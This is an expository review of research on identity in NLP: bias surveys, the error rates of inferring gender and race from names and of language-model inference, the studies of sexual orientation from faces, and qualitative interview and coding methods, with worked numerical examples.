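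Ghosh and Wilson found that 163 of their 189 papers offered a new benchmark or a new method for reducing bias. Selection also affects this figure. They screened papers for whether each one produced or improved an AI system, so the figure is weak evidence that the field prefers building to understanding. The number of papers that explained how to apply their findings in real systems is more informative. Only 20 did, so even by engineering standards, much of this work stops before it solves the problem that motivated it.

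The surveys also include no comparison with qualitative research, so they cannot show whether interviewers choose their method out of habit less often. The surveys are not entirely independent, because Devinney and Hobbs also worked on the one by Weber and colleagues.

### Why researchers work with what they have

The best-documented reason is the availability of data. Ghosh and Wilson found that 151 of their 189 papers studied gender bias, compared with 57 on race or ethnicity. Some researchers said gender bias is among the easiest kinds to study because large data sets with gender labels already exist. Of the 151 papers, 138 considered only two genders, and 114 of those mentioned this as a limitation, often citing the available labels. This explanation is plausible because anyone who reuses a data set inherits its categories, although researchers may give whichever reason sounds most respectable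 in a limitations section.

Research on counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech, shows the pattern clearly. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, reviewed 74 NLP studies of counterspeech. Close to half reused an existing data set, and two-thirds of those chose CONAN or one of its successors. CONAN was an influential early project for which staff of non-governmental organisations wrote the replies in 2019. Dinkar and colleagues found signs that researchers had consulted stakeholders in only about ten studies, while in 26 the authors or other academics labelled or judged the replies themselves. The experts' work on CONAN thus made it easier for later researchers to proceed without consulting experts.

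Competitions attract researchers in a similar way. In an NLP shared task, organisers publish a data set and a problem, and teams compete to solve it. Weber and colleagues report that a Spanish shared task on detecting "hope speech", or supportive messages, drew 8 papers in 2023 and 16 in 2024, though only half of the second edition concerned queer people. English-language NLP research has hardly covered the subject. A ready-made problem can therefore draw researchers to a neglected topic, as well as keep them working on an overused one.

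Peer review probably matters too, although the evidence is less direct. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, drawn from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They checked more than 3,500 sentences for qualities that the papers presented as strengths. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and novelty in 77%. Only 15% connected the project to a societal need, and one paper discussed possible harms. Conference acceptance affects researchers' careers, so Birhane and colleagues reason that authors write to win over reviewers and that their papers therefore show what they expect reviewers to value.

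That is a sensible inference, but they did not examine any reviews. They chose highly cited papers for their influence rather than as a typical sample, and the papers are about machine learning in general. Their readers agreed only moderately on which values each paper contained (kappa 0.45), though better on whether it appealed to a social need (0.60). On identity research in particular, Weber and colleagues remarked in an earlier draft that tasks involving neopronouns, newer pronouns such as "xe", are easy to measure and to justify to reviewers, but they removed the remark from the later version. Their opinion carries some weight because they publish in the field, but they offered no data for it.

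Birhane and colleagues also tried to automate their own reading. Keyword searches and basic classifiers missed values that authors expressed indirectly, which would have skewed the survey towards values that were easy to spot. The team therefore continued by hand. Current language models might do better.

There is less evidence about training. Blodgett and colleagues found that most papers proposing ways to measure or reduce bias made little use of relevant research outside NLP, though work on stereotypes was a partial exception. Hobbs found similar gaps in papers on sexuality. These findings would fit with computer scientists learning little social science, but neither survey covered researchers' education. Telling researchers about the problem does not seem to be enough. Blodgett and colleagues urged them to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, and other researchers cited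 the paper more than 1,400 times in under five years. Yet Ghosh and Wilson found only three later papers that explicitly referred to this advice when defining bias.

Involving people also takes money, contacts and time. One team in the counterspeech review used online crowdworkers because it had no direct access to staff at suitable organisations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that building trust with a community can take a long time, which is a disadvantage for researchers with conference deadlines. However, *Advancing Data Equity* (2025) reports that 84% of the NLP practitioners surveyed considered it at least fairly feasible to involve outside communities in labelling data. Their answers don't commit anyone to paying for this, and by the labelling stage researchers have usually chosen the question and the categories.

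Conference organisers can change some of these incentives. The organisers of a 2020 workshop on gender bias in NLP required every submission to state what harm it addressed and who suffered it, and had reviewers from the humanities and social sciences assess the statements. Devinney and colleagues welcome the rule but do not measure its effect. The share of papers that used only two genders fell from 94% to 82% between their two groups of papers, but they had collected the groups in different ways, so the rule may not have contributed to the drop.

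They show from their own work how an explicit definition can help. They planned to study how news articles describe men, women and people who are neither, and defined the categories in advance. When they checked the results against the definitions, they found that the last category consisted mainly of references to mixed groups of men and women, because the articles hardly mentioned nonbinary people. They noticed this early enough to collect different texts.

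## What goes wrong when a model infers who people are?

Names give the clearest evidence of how inferred categories affect a result, because researchers have checked the software's guesses against people's own answers. The largest check, reported in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023), began as a side task in a study of who publishes social science. Article databases list authors' names but not their gender or race, so most such research guesses both from the name. Lockhart, King and Munsch also wanted to know about sexuality, disability and family background, which researchers rarely try to infer from names, so they emailed a survey to authors in sociology, economics and communication. About 14% replied, or 19,924 people. In *What's in a Name?*, a post about the project, they recall thinking that the comparison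 between guesses and answers might fill a paragraph in an appendix.

### How often the guesses are wrong, and for whom

If 77% of the people called Leslie on a tool's reference list are women, the tool usually labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%.

Lockhart and colleagues tested four tools for inferring gender and four for inferring race. The best gender tool mislabeled 4.4% of people, and genderize.io, the most popular, mislabeled 4.6%. The race tools mislabeled 14% to 53%. (Gautam and colleagues give the overall range as 4.6% to 86%, but they seem to have mistaken 86%, the accuracy of the best race tool, for an error rate.) These figures understate how often the tools fail, because they leave out everyone a tool didn't label and count a race label as correct if it matches any of the categories a person chose.

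| Group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| **Gender (genderize.io)** | |
| Everyone | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Nonbinary people | 100% |
| **Race (predictrace, the best of the four)** | |
| Everyone | 14% |
| White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese people | under 10% |
| Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African people | 55% to 80% |

Women got the wrong label 3.5 times as often as men. The figure for transgender people needs careful interpretation, because 92% of those errors involve people who are also nonbinary, and a tool with two labels cannot label them correctly. The error rate for transgender men was 8%.

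The errors also affect groups that seem unrelated to gender or names. Among people who are not transgender, those with disabilities got the wrong gender label 60% more often than others. Errors in race labels varied with parents' education, but in opposite directions for Black and Indian authors, and the paper's results and discussion are inconsistent about which direction applied to which group. A researcher who corrected every Black author's data by the same amount would therefore still get a distorted picture of class.

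Lockhart and colleagues could find these errors only because they had asked people how they identify. Gautam and colleagues conclude that nobody should take a name-based analysis seriously without self-reported data from the same setting. That standard is too strict for a study of perception but right for a study of who people are. The setting matters even within a single profession. Women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. A tool tuned to the whole membership would probably undercount women in the sex and gender section and overcount them in the mathematical sociology section.

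### What to do with an ambiguous name

Some names carry little information, even when the reference list is long. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of 张伟 and 张薇, a masculine and a feminine Mandarin name that both become "Zhang Wei" in the Latin alphabet. Researchers usually either give such a name the majority label or drop the person from the study, and both choices distort the result.

Under the majority rule, if a tool rates the name Miaoran as 60% female, it labels every Miaoran a woman, so all its errors for that name are in the same direction. The rule does the most harm to people whose names are missing from the list. *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore, 2023) combined 36 sources covering more than 500,000 names, then examined the names still missing. Most of the people with those names in the test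 data were men, so guessing "male" for everyone matched up to 77.5% of the labels, about as well as a paid service did, even though it misclassified every woman.

Dropping people whose names are hard to classify can make an estimate less accurate, even though it seems more cautious. In a list of NLP researchers that Van Buskirk and colleagues used, 85% of the men had common, strongly gendered names, but only 78% of the women did. The list records 72.7% of the researchers as men. Van Buskirk and colleagues got 73.2% when they labelled everyone they could, and 74.5% when they kept only the clear names. The problem grows when a study covers more of the world. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* warns that a confidence threshold disproportionately excludes people from Asian countries. For race in the United States, *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) shows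 that thresholds inflate the share of white authors.

*Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (Mohammad, 2020), which Gautam and colleagues criticise, is a good test of how much this matters. It labelled authors' gender using an existing list and first names that belong to one gender at least 95% of the time, which covered 28,682 of 37,733 authors. Women made up 29.7% of those labelled, and their share had not risen since 2006. The share among all authors would be 23% if everyone left out were a man, and 47% if everyone left out were a woman. Neither extreme is plausible, and the real figure may well be close to 30%. The flat trend is less certain, because the proportion of authors without a label grew steadily, and Chinese names are especially likely to lack one.

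### One thousand people and two labels

Suppose a researcher studies 1,000 people, of whom 480 are women, 480 are men and 40 are nonbinary. Her software labels each person as either a woman or a man. It labels 95% of the women and 95% of the men correctly, and it labels half of the nonbinary people as women and half as men.

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 456 | 24 | 480 |
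| Men | 24 | 456 | 480 |
| Nonbinary people | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The software classifies 912 people correctly, an accuracy of 91.2%. It labels half of the group as women, although the true figure is 48%, and labels no one as nonbinary. Better software could in principle remove the 48 errors about women and men, but the 40 errors about nonbinary people were certain before anyone ran this software.

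A larger sample makes the researcher's reported range less likely to include the truth, because it narrows the range without correcting the model's errors. With 1,000 people, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so she would report that women make up between 47% and 53%, which happens to include the true figure. With 100,000 people and the same error rates, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points. She would then report between 49.7% and 50.3%, which excludes the true figure, and she would still find no nonbinary people.

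Mislabelling people can distort comparisons more seriously than counts. Suppose 10% of women, 10% of men and 40% of nonbinary people avoid going to the doctor. If a model labels everyone "woman" or "man", the rate could be 11.2% for both labels. A researcher would then conclude that gender makes no difference, although nonbinary people avoid doctors at four times the rate of women and men.

Similar problems have occurred in health records. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* describes how poor ethnicity data in Scotland hid a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers. It also cites a study of US data in which existing labels, some inferred by software, were wrong for more than 80% of people who call themselves American Indian or Alaska Native.

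### What language models change

The training data of large language models contains many more names than any single reference list. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports that these models match or beat the standard US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. But a model that scores well on the names it labels may still give a poor estimate for a whole population.

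In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested how well three small language models and several older tools infer race from names. They used 19,998 voters in North Carolina, a state that records the race voters report. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy, 89.3%, but it labelled only half of the voters. For the rest, it refused or answered "Unknown". When pyethnicity, an older tool, labelled only that many voters, choosing those it was most confident about, its accuracy was 94.1%.

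When a language model declines to label people, it brings back the problem of exclusion, even though the researcher didn't choose to leave anyone out. Haiku gave no label to 75% of the Black voters, compared with 18% of the Hispanic voters. An estimate based on its labels would have put the Black share of the sample at 9.7%, when it was 25%. The refusal rate also depended heavily on the wording of the request, and one version led to refusals for 99% of names.

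Pipal and colleagues also compared party membership. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of about 53 percentage points. With Haiku's labels the gap was 34 points, and with labels from Qwen 2.5, which labelled nearly everyone, it was 19 points. Each labelled group included people from the other groups, which pulled the averages together. Errors can also widen a gap. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but with Haiku's labels the difference was 10.3 years, mostly because the Black voters it labelled "Unknown" tended to be older.

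Whole texts contain more clues than a name, but models still misjudge some groups more often than others. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that software had flagged as stating the user's identity, then had a language model infer it from the rest. The model scored 0.76 for gender on a scale from 0 to 1, but it mistook half of the women for men. It also misread the country of about half of the Pakistani users, often as the United States or Britain, and it correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over.

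Other tests found similar errors. A more traditional classifier in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) misclassified 14.4% of women and 8.1% of men, and its errors were related to personality. That would distort any study that used the labels to compare men's and women's personalities. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), one small model labeled no accounts female, though the sample was small.

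### Faces and sexual orientation

The best-known attempt to infer identity from faces is the dating-site study that Shah objected to, Kosinski and Wang's *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018). Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, their software picked out the gay man 81% of the time. The Register (2019) reports that Kosinski and Wang took this result as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexuality and facial shape.

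Other researchers replied that the software might be picking up grooming and camera angle. A photograph taken from below makes the jaw look larger, for example, and people on a dating site choose pictures that will appeal to the partners they want. If that explains the result, the software detects differences in how gay and straight people present themselves on dating sites.

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, tested both explanations on 20,910 new photographs. A similar model was right about 68% of the men and 77% of the women. A second model was right about 63% and 72%, even though it used only heavily blurred pictures, which preserve colour and brightness but very little of the face. That makes facial structure look much less important, but it does not show that the first model relied on the same clues as the second. The study also contains evidence against the simplest version of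 the reply, since the models' predictions held up when people deliberately changed their makeup, glasses, facial hair or the angle of their head. Leuner left open how much comes from the face and how much from "grooming, presentation, and lifestyle".

*Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on a statistics blog, questions how Kosinski and Wang chose which users to remove when they balanced their groups. The meaning of the basic association is still disputed, but the association itself is hard to dismiss because it also appeared in Leuner's photographs and, according to the original authors, in another replication in 2022.

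Even a real association would identify individuals badly. Kosinski and Wang balanced their sample to include about as many gay people as straight people. Suppose instead that 50 men in a group of 1,000 are gay, and that software is right about 80% of the gay men and 80% of the straight men. It would label 40 gay men and 190 straight men as gay, so more than four in five of the men it labeled gay would be straight.

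Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, although data protection law still applies to them. The ban also does not cover systems that infer these traits from names or written posts, because those are not biometric data. Automated gender recognition, which classifies people as men or women from their faces or voices, is still allowed under the ban because gender is not on the list.

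Critics of automated gender recognition object to more than its errors. Keyes thinks it harms trans people however well it works. Lockhart and colleagues add that such software can control who gets into a building or receives a service, and that it may strengthen the false belief that anyone can see a person's gender at a glance. They also cite evidence that people find it more harmful to be misgendered by an algorithm than by a person. For some traits, a correct label is more dangerous than a wrong one. Gautam and colleagues point out that inferring the religion or ethnicity of people from a persecuted group can threaten their safety, and a more accurate tool would threaten more of them.

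Developers now train some models to decline such requests. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) reproduces answers from models that were shown photographs and asked about sexual orientation. One answer states that no visual cue reliably indicates it. Another mentions features "often associated with the LGBTQ community" in one of the pictures, then declines to judge. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned the stereotype.

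### Which errors could better data fix?

Some of these errors come from gaps in the data. Lockhart and colleagues tested two versions of one tool for inferring race, and the version trained on voters in North Carolina did worse than the version trained on voters in Florida. They think more data might help in that case. A model that mistakes Pakistani users for British ones might also improve with more text from Pakistan.

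More data of the same kind does not help when a name is ambiguous. Pipal and colleagues also tested 10,000 Chinese first names in the Latin alphabet, using records of how many men and women have each one. They deliberately included many ambiguous names. Software that had these complete records and always chose the more common gender for each name would classify 79.7% of people correctly. For the most ambiguous names, every tool was right between 50.9% and 52.0% of the time, barely better than chance. The original Chinese characters would help, but English-language databases have usually discarded them. Van Buskirk and colleagues found that adding a guess at each person's country brought no consistent improvement.

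The data don't show whether someone is nonbinary. Adding a third label would help only if the software had evidence for when to use it, and a gender-neutral name is not enough. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which only half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their name chose a gender-neutral one. Many men and women also have gender-neutral names, such as Alex.

Pronouns are better evidence, but they are not the same thing as gender. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) tests language models on sentences such as one in which Alex "cried loudly" and the pronoun is "xe", and accepts only "non-binary" as Alex's gender. This is a sensible way to test whether a model relies on the pronoun or the name, but it would fail as a rule for classifying real people, because many nonbinary people use "she" or "he".

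Researchers can also narrow their question when their software lacks a label. In *Robust Quantification of Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature*, Nagaraj and Kejriwal (2022) counted male and female characters in 2,426 books but left out nonbinary and trans characters because they could find no software to identify them. They checked 100 of the labels by hand and found one error. This kind of check is more reliable for fictional characters than for living people, because the only evidence of a character's gender is in the book. But it covered only characters the software could label, and a reader looking for nonbinary and trans characters might have found some.

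Asking people their gender does not solve every problem either. Rasmussen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Inclusive Methods in Studies of STEM Practitioners*, listed how 119 studies of gender equity in science and engineering determined gender. Many used an algorithm to infer it from first names, at least one had observers judge it by looking at people, and others gave no method. Several studies let people describe their gender freely but then excluded everyone who was nonbinary.

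### When a name is a good measure

Rasmussen and colleagues advise researchers never to automate the assignment of gender. That is good advice for studying who people are, but it would also rule out some sound research on how others treat them. An editor may know only the name of an unfamiliar author. Lockhart and colleagues approve of a study that compared how journals treated authors with East Asian and British-sounding names, because the researchers inferred ethnicity from the same information that editors had. Classifying an author with a British-sounding name as British is not an error in such a study, even if the author identifies as Chinese.

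Researchers who study how people perceive identity still have to ask the people doing the perceiving. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* provides ratings of the race that people associate with 1,000 American first names, and ratings of 336 names on 26 social and personal characteristics. Names that suggest the same race and gender vary widely on the other characteristics. So if employers reject one CV more often than another, they may be reacting to the social class that the name suggests as well as to race. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing names that differ mainly in the trait they want to study.

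A mismatch between how others perceive people and how they identify can be worth measuring. Lockhart and colleagues describe a health study that compared the gender people reported with the gender inferred from their voices, and treated a mismatch as a sign that others often misgender the person. Inference can be useful for other purposes too, if researchers do not mistake it for identity. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026), a language model uses a post and the user's biography to label social media users as affiliated with a group or not. The label helps other software tell reclaimed slurs from abuse, and the team says explicitly that this does not verify anyone's identity.

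Mohammad defends the study of NLP authors partly by appealing to how readers perceive an author's gender. Papers whose first author had a woman's name received 37.6 citations on average, compared with 50.4 for men, and the gap appeared in 54 of 66 research topics. The medians were much closer, at 11 and 13, so a small number of highly cited papers by men account for much of the difference in the averages. Dropping ambiguous names does less harm to this comparison than to the count of authors, because the comparison is about what readers assume from a name.

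Mohammad also defends the study on the grounds that it estimates totals and does not try to classify individuals. Errors can cancel out in a total, as in the example of 1,000 people, where the software mistook 24 women for men and 24 men for women. But the ratio of women to men stays correct only if the two kinds of error are equal in number, which equal error rates do not guarantee. If a group contains 300 women and 700 men, software that labels 95% of each correctly will mislabel 15 women and 35 men, and count 320 women.

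A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the total. She subtracts the 5% of men who get the wrong label from the reported share of 32%, then divides by 0.90, which is the 95% of women who get the right label minus that same 5%. This gives the true figure, 30%. To learn the rates, she has to survey a sample of the same population. The correction works only for that population as a whole and would give the wrong answer for Chinese women, whose error rate is far higher.

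Comparisons between groups need more elaborate methods. Many tools can report a probability for each group instead of a single label, and Lockhart and colleagues recommend using these probabilities to estimate totals. In the North Carolina data, adding up pyethnicity's probabilities gave the Black share to within 0.3 percentage points. But for the gap in party membership, every set of probabilities that Pipal and colleagues used this way gave less than half the true difference. A newer method called BIRDiE, which estimates race and party together, gave a gap of 54.1 points, compared with the true figure of 52.9. It assumes that name and party are unrelated among people of the same race in the same area. Pipal and colleagues found no sign that this was false, but their test was limited, and they know of no validated equivalent for gender or for names outside the United States.

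Supporters of name inference often argue that there is no alternative. Santamaría and Mihaljević, in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (2018), agree that asking people is best, but call automated inference "unavoidable" for large historical studies. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* makes a similar case for present-day databases that are too large to survey. The argument is reasonable if the aim is a rough total and the names are informative, but it assumes that the study should go ahead. In 2019, Mihaljević, Santamaría and two colleagues concluded that such research could include all genders only if it stopped using names and photographs as proxies.

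A researcher cannot recover the 40 nonbinary people in the example by correcting the labels, because the software produces no count of them to adjust. She could instead estimate their share by surveying a sample.

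## What can interviews and case studies find out about identity?

A survey with fixed answers could show how many nonbinary people keep their gender to themselves at work and how many choose each reason on the researcher's list, but it could not reveal a reason she left off. Interviews and case studies can, because people answer in their own words and the researcher can ask what they mean. These methods reach far fewer people, though, so she learns little about how common any reason is.

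### From choosing people to finding themes

Interviewers seldom choose people at random. In purposive sampling, they choose people who probably know something useful about the question. A study of nonbinary people's silence about their gender at work might include some who have told their colleagues and some who have told nobody, and both builders and office staff. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, studied how people of different genders judge ChatGPT's stories about gender. They interviewed nine nonbinary or transgender people first, then recruited eight women and eight men with similar experience of AI. Matching their experience made it less likely that differences of opinion came from differences in expertise.

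In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a guide but can reorder or skip questions and follow up on unexpected answers. The guide in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) states that not every participant got the same questions in the same order. Good questions leave room for unexpected answers, as in "Can you tell me about a time when gender came up at work?" A question like "Do you keep quiet because you fear discrimination?" suggests the answer.

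Software now usually makes the first transcript, and people then correct it. For *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of transgender and nonbinary software engineering students, two researchers checked transcripts that kept the hesitations, giggles and long pauses. These details can matter because someone who pauses for three seconds before saying "fine" may not mean it.

The researcher then codes the transcript by giving passages short labels, called codes, for the ideas in them. This has nothing to do with programming, and *An IDR Framework of Opportunities and Barriers between HCI and NLP* (Inie and Derczynski, 2021) uses "coding" as its example of a word that misleads people when the two fields meet. (HCI is human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology.) Suppose an interviewer asks Andrea, the insurance employee in Munich, why they have never told clients that they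 are nonbinary. Here is an invented answer with one possible set of codes.

| Andrea's answer | Code |
|---|---|
| "They see my name on an email and decide I'm a woman." | Clients guess gender from name |
| "I could correct them, but then the call is about me, and they rang about a burst pipe." | Correction would take over the call |
| "My boss has never said a word against it." | No objection from manager |
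| "But part of my pay comes from renewals, so I don't experiment." | Pay depends on clients |
| "And honestly, it's restful. For ten minutes I'm just the insurance person." | "Restful" |

The last code is Andrea's own word. Researchers call this in vivo coding, and it keeps them from translating an unfamiliar idea into a familiar one too soon. For example, a hurried coder might label the line about pay "fear of discrimination", but Andrea hasn't said that any client would discriminate, and the interviewer could ask whether she thinks so.

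A theme is a pattern across interviews that helps answer the research question. If a nurse says that patients have enough to worry about, and a teacher says that parents' evening is about the child, the researcher might group both remarks with Andrea's burst pipe under "keeping the conversation on the other person's needs". She should then look for interviews that don't fit, such as one with a salesman who tells every client and has never regretted it. "Restful" may belong to a different theme, in which silence is a relief rather than a sacrifice. A questionnaire about barriers to openness would probably have missed that theme.

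Coding interview transcripts takes a long time. In Gaba and colleagues' study, one researcher read all 25 transcripts and drafted a codebook, a list of codes with their meanings. The whole team met repeatedly over a year to revise it, moving from codes that describe what people said to codes that interpret it.

Because so much depends on interpretation, researchers also practise reflexivity, which means examining how their own position affects what they find. *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reports on focus groups (interviews with several people at once) about disability. It discloses that the main moderator, who also did the first round of coding, did not identify as disabled, although others on the team did. This disclosure is useful, but it doesn't show readers what the moderator missed. For *Beyond the Binary*, the researchers wrote notes after each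 interview and used their reading of the transcripts to question their assumptions, which is more likely to change the analysis than disclosure alone.

### Case studies

In a case study of Andrea's office, the researcher could read the personnel form and old emails, sit in on meetings and interview the staff, then compare what she learned from each. The form might offer only "Herr" and "Frau", the German for Mr and Ms. The personnel manager might say that nobody has ever asked for another option, and Andrea might explain that asking would mean coming out to the manager. From the manager's records alone, the researcher could have concluded that nobody wanted a change.

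*The Bureaucracy of Gender* (Ransden, 2025), a master's thesis, combines sources on a much larger scale to study how identity documents affect transgender people in the United States. It uses the policies of all 50 states, 809 posts from an online forum and interviews with transgender organisers. The policies give the official requirements, and the posts can add applicants' accounts of what happened when they applied. However, people who had trouble probably post more often than people whose licence arrived on time, so the number of complaints would be a poor guide to how often applications go wrong.

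A single case can disprove a general claim, though it can't show how common something is. If a company says that staff who want a third option on the form always ask for it, Andrea's case disproves this, because Andrea wanted one and didn't ask.

### Disputed standards

In *H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research*, Crabtree describes submitting a study of how practitioners deal with risk in AI to a journal that rejected it. A reviewer could not accept results from "5 people interviewed in total". Other researchers in human–computer interaction reported that reviewers had told them a few interviews could not yield new insights, or had asked for tables of participants' demographics and scores for agreement between coders.

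Crabtree blames positivism, the view that research on people should imitate the natural sciences by measuring facts and looking for laws. The classic example is Émile Durkheim's 1897 study of suicide, which compared rates across European countries and explained them by social forces. Crabtree prefers the tradition of the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, who thought researchers had to understand human life from within its own history and culture. On this view, a reviewer who asks whether five people are representative has misunderstood the study, because it was not meant to estimate a rate.

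That is a good answer if the study avoids claims about rates. But sample size also matters because a researcher who stops early may miss whole kinds of experience. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) justifies its sample size by the usual practice in its field, which shows that the number is normal but not that it is enough. *Beyond the Binary* reports reaching saturation, the point at which further interviews add no new themes, within eleven interviews. This is a better reason because it depends on what the interviews contained, but people with an unusual experience may not have been among the eleven.

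Researchers are similarly divided over whether to measure coder agreement. Two people can code the same transcripts separately and measure their agreement with a score such as Cohen's kappa. Gaba and colleagues did not, because they had reached their interpretations through discussion and they thought a score calculated afterwards would not have made the analysis more rigorous. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), an interview study of students, the researchers met to challenge each other's readings but did not try to agree. For *Beyond the Binary*, by contrast, two researchers coded two randomly chosen interviews as training and a reliability check before one of them coded the rest. Inie and Derczynski say there is no single correct way to assess reliability. They also point out that disagreement between people labelling data for NLP can be informative, because sometimes only a minority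 of them know enough to do the task.

Whether agreement between coders matters depends on how the researcher uses the codes. If she reports that 18 of 25 people described fear, readers need to know that another coder would also have counted about 18. Agreement matters less when she reports that some people find silence restful, because Andrea's words are the evidence and readers can judge for themselves whether the code fits.

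Crabtree proposes five other criteria: the researchers' reflexivity about their methods, how evident the findings are, the concepts the study offers to guide later research, how far its analysis reaches, and its relevance to the field. These suit interpretive work better than counting participants does, but they give readers little protection against a researcher who leaves out interviews that don't fit the findings. Putting a participant number beside each quotation, which Crabtree counts as a positivist demand, would help. It takes little effort and shows whether most of the evidence comes from just two people.

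### What people objected to

*Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) reports interviews with 13 transgender people about software that infers gender from faces, bodies or voices. Earlier technical papers had treated transgender faces mainly as a problem for accuracy, and some described medical transition as a kind of disguise. Hamidi and colleagues recruited the participants, three of whom worked in technology, through Facebook groups, professional contacts and fliers in community centres. The phone interviews averaged about 85 minutes and covered participants' own experiences, then scenarios in which such software is used for marketing, security or robots.

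All 13 interviewees had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit for the people whose gender the software would infer. Several rejected the premise that gender is visible. One technologist said that adding categories would not help. A study that measured only error rates could not have found this objection, because the objection would apply even to software that made no errors on its test data.

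Seven of the participants thought a mistake by a machine was worse than one by a person, three thought it was the same and three thought it was better. Their reasons are more informative than the count. Some would take a computer's verdict more seriously because people regard computers as objective. Others pointed out that you can correct a person. One, who thought a machine's mistake would be easier to bear, would conclude only that "this machine is stupid" and think less of its designers. The count is also less reliable than it looks, because Hamidi and colleagues list one participant both among those who thought a machine's mistake would be worse because machines seem objective and among those who thought it would be better.

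One participant described choosing the angle of his jaw in photographs to look more masculine. Critics suspected that choices like this explained Kosinski and Wang's results on dating-site photographs. Software can detect a pattern in such pictures, but the participant could explain how and why he produced it.

The main weakness is that the study didn't have the software classify any of the participants, so they were predicting how they would feel if it did. This weakens their estimates of how much a mistake would hurt, but not their objections to the software's purpose.

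### Harms that the usual labels miss

Developers often check a chatbot with a toxicity classifier, which scores how abusive a text is. Gadiraju and colleagues instead asked disabled people to judge a chatbot's output. They held 19 online focus groups with 56 people, whose disabilities included blindness, hearing loss and difficulty with movement, speech or memory. A moderator first asked the chatbot for things such as a story about a person with disabilities completing a task. Participants discussed the result, then took over the chat. Afterwards they rated dialogues from other groups and suggested better terms for rating them. The researchers sorted what people said into 34 codes in seven categories.

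Participants seldom called the stories toxic or offensive, but they objected to subtler problems. The chatbot repeatedly wrote about wheelchairs, though many participants had other disabilities. In one story a little girl carries a wheelchair user across the street, and in another a man with no legs becomes a successful comedian and buys two new legs. Participants recognised "inspiration porn", stories that use disabled people to make others feel inspired. They suggested 33 alternative descriptions for rating such texts, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy".

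The comedian story contains no insult, so a classifier trained to find insults could easily give it a good score. Someone could use the participants' 33 terms to train a better classifier, but only because the focus groups had supplied them.

Later evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond one chatbot. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compares AI ratings with those of 190 people. The AI systems rated ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did. *DisaBench* (2026) evaluates newer models on 525 prompts and responses. Overt toxicity was rare, but some responses expressed pity or gave harmful advice. One model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done.

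Gaba and colleagues found something similar for gender. They had ChatGPT write 40 stories each about a man, a woman, a nonbinary person and a "person", and counted recurring words and topics. "Resilience" appeared 27 times in the stories about women and 21 times in those about nonbinary people, so that count did not set the nonbinary characters apart. Other counts did show that these characters' troubles centred on their identity. The interviews showed how readers reacted to this. One nonbinary participant found the stories condescending, and a woman remarked that nonbinary people are "not a mythical creature". Two of the men saw nothing wrong. The stories were generated in February 2024 with a free version of ChatGPT that is now old, so they are poor evidence about current models.

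Interviews sometimes make a measurement harder to interpret, which can be useful. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. They prompted three language models to fill in questionnaires on aggression and submissiveness as people of a stated race, gender, income and age, 5,400 times in all. Every model rated Asian men as more submissive than white men, by 5 to 12 points on a scale from 16 to 80. One model rated Asian men as more aggressive than white men, and another rated them as less aggressive.

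Wang and colleagues then interviewed 12 people who used AI companions and had them try a prototype. Some disliked it when the chatbot kept mentioning its race but still expected its answers to reflect a particular culture. They also disagreed about which portrayals were stereotypes. Removing every difference between the characters would therefore disappoint some users, although pleasing users does not justify a result that demeans other people. None of the 12 was Indigenous, even though the largest gap in aggression on the questionnaires was for Indigenous characters.

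### Why good data predicted lives badly

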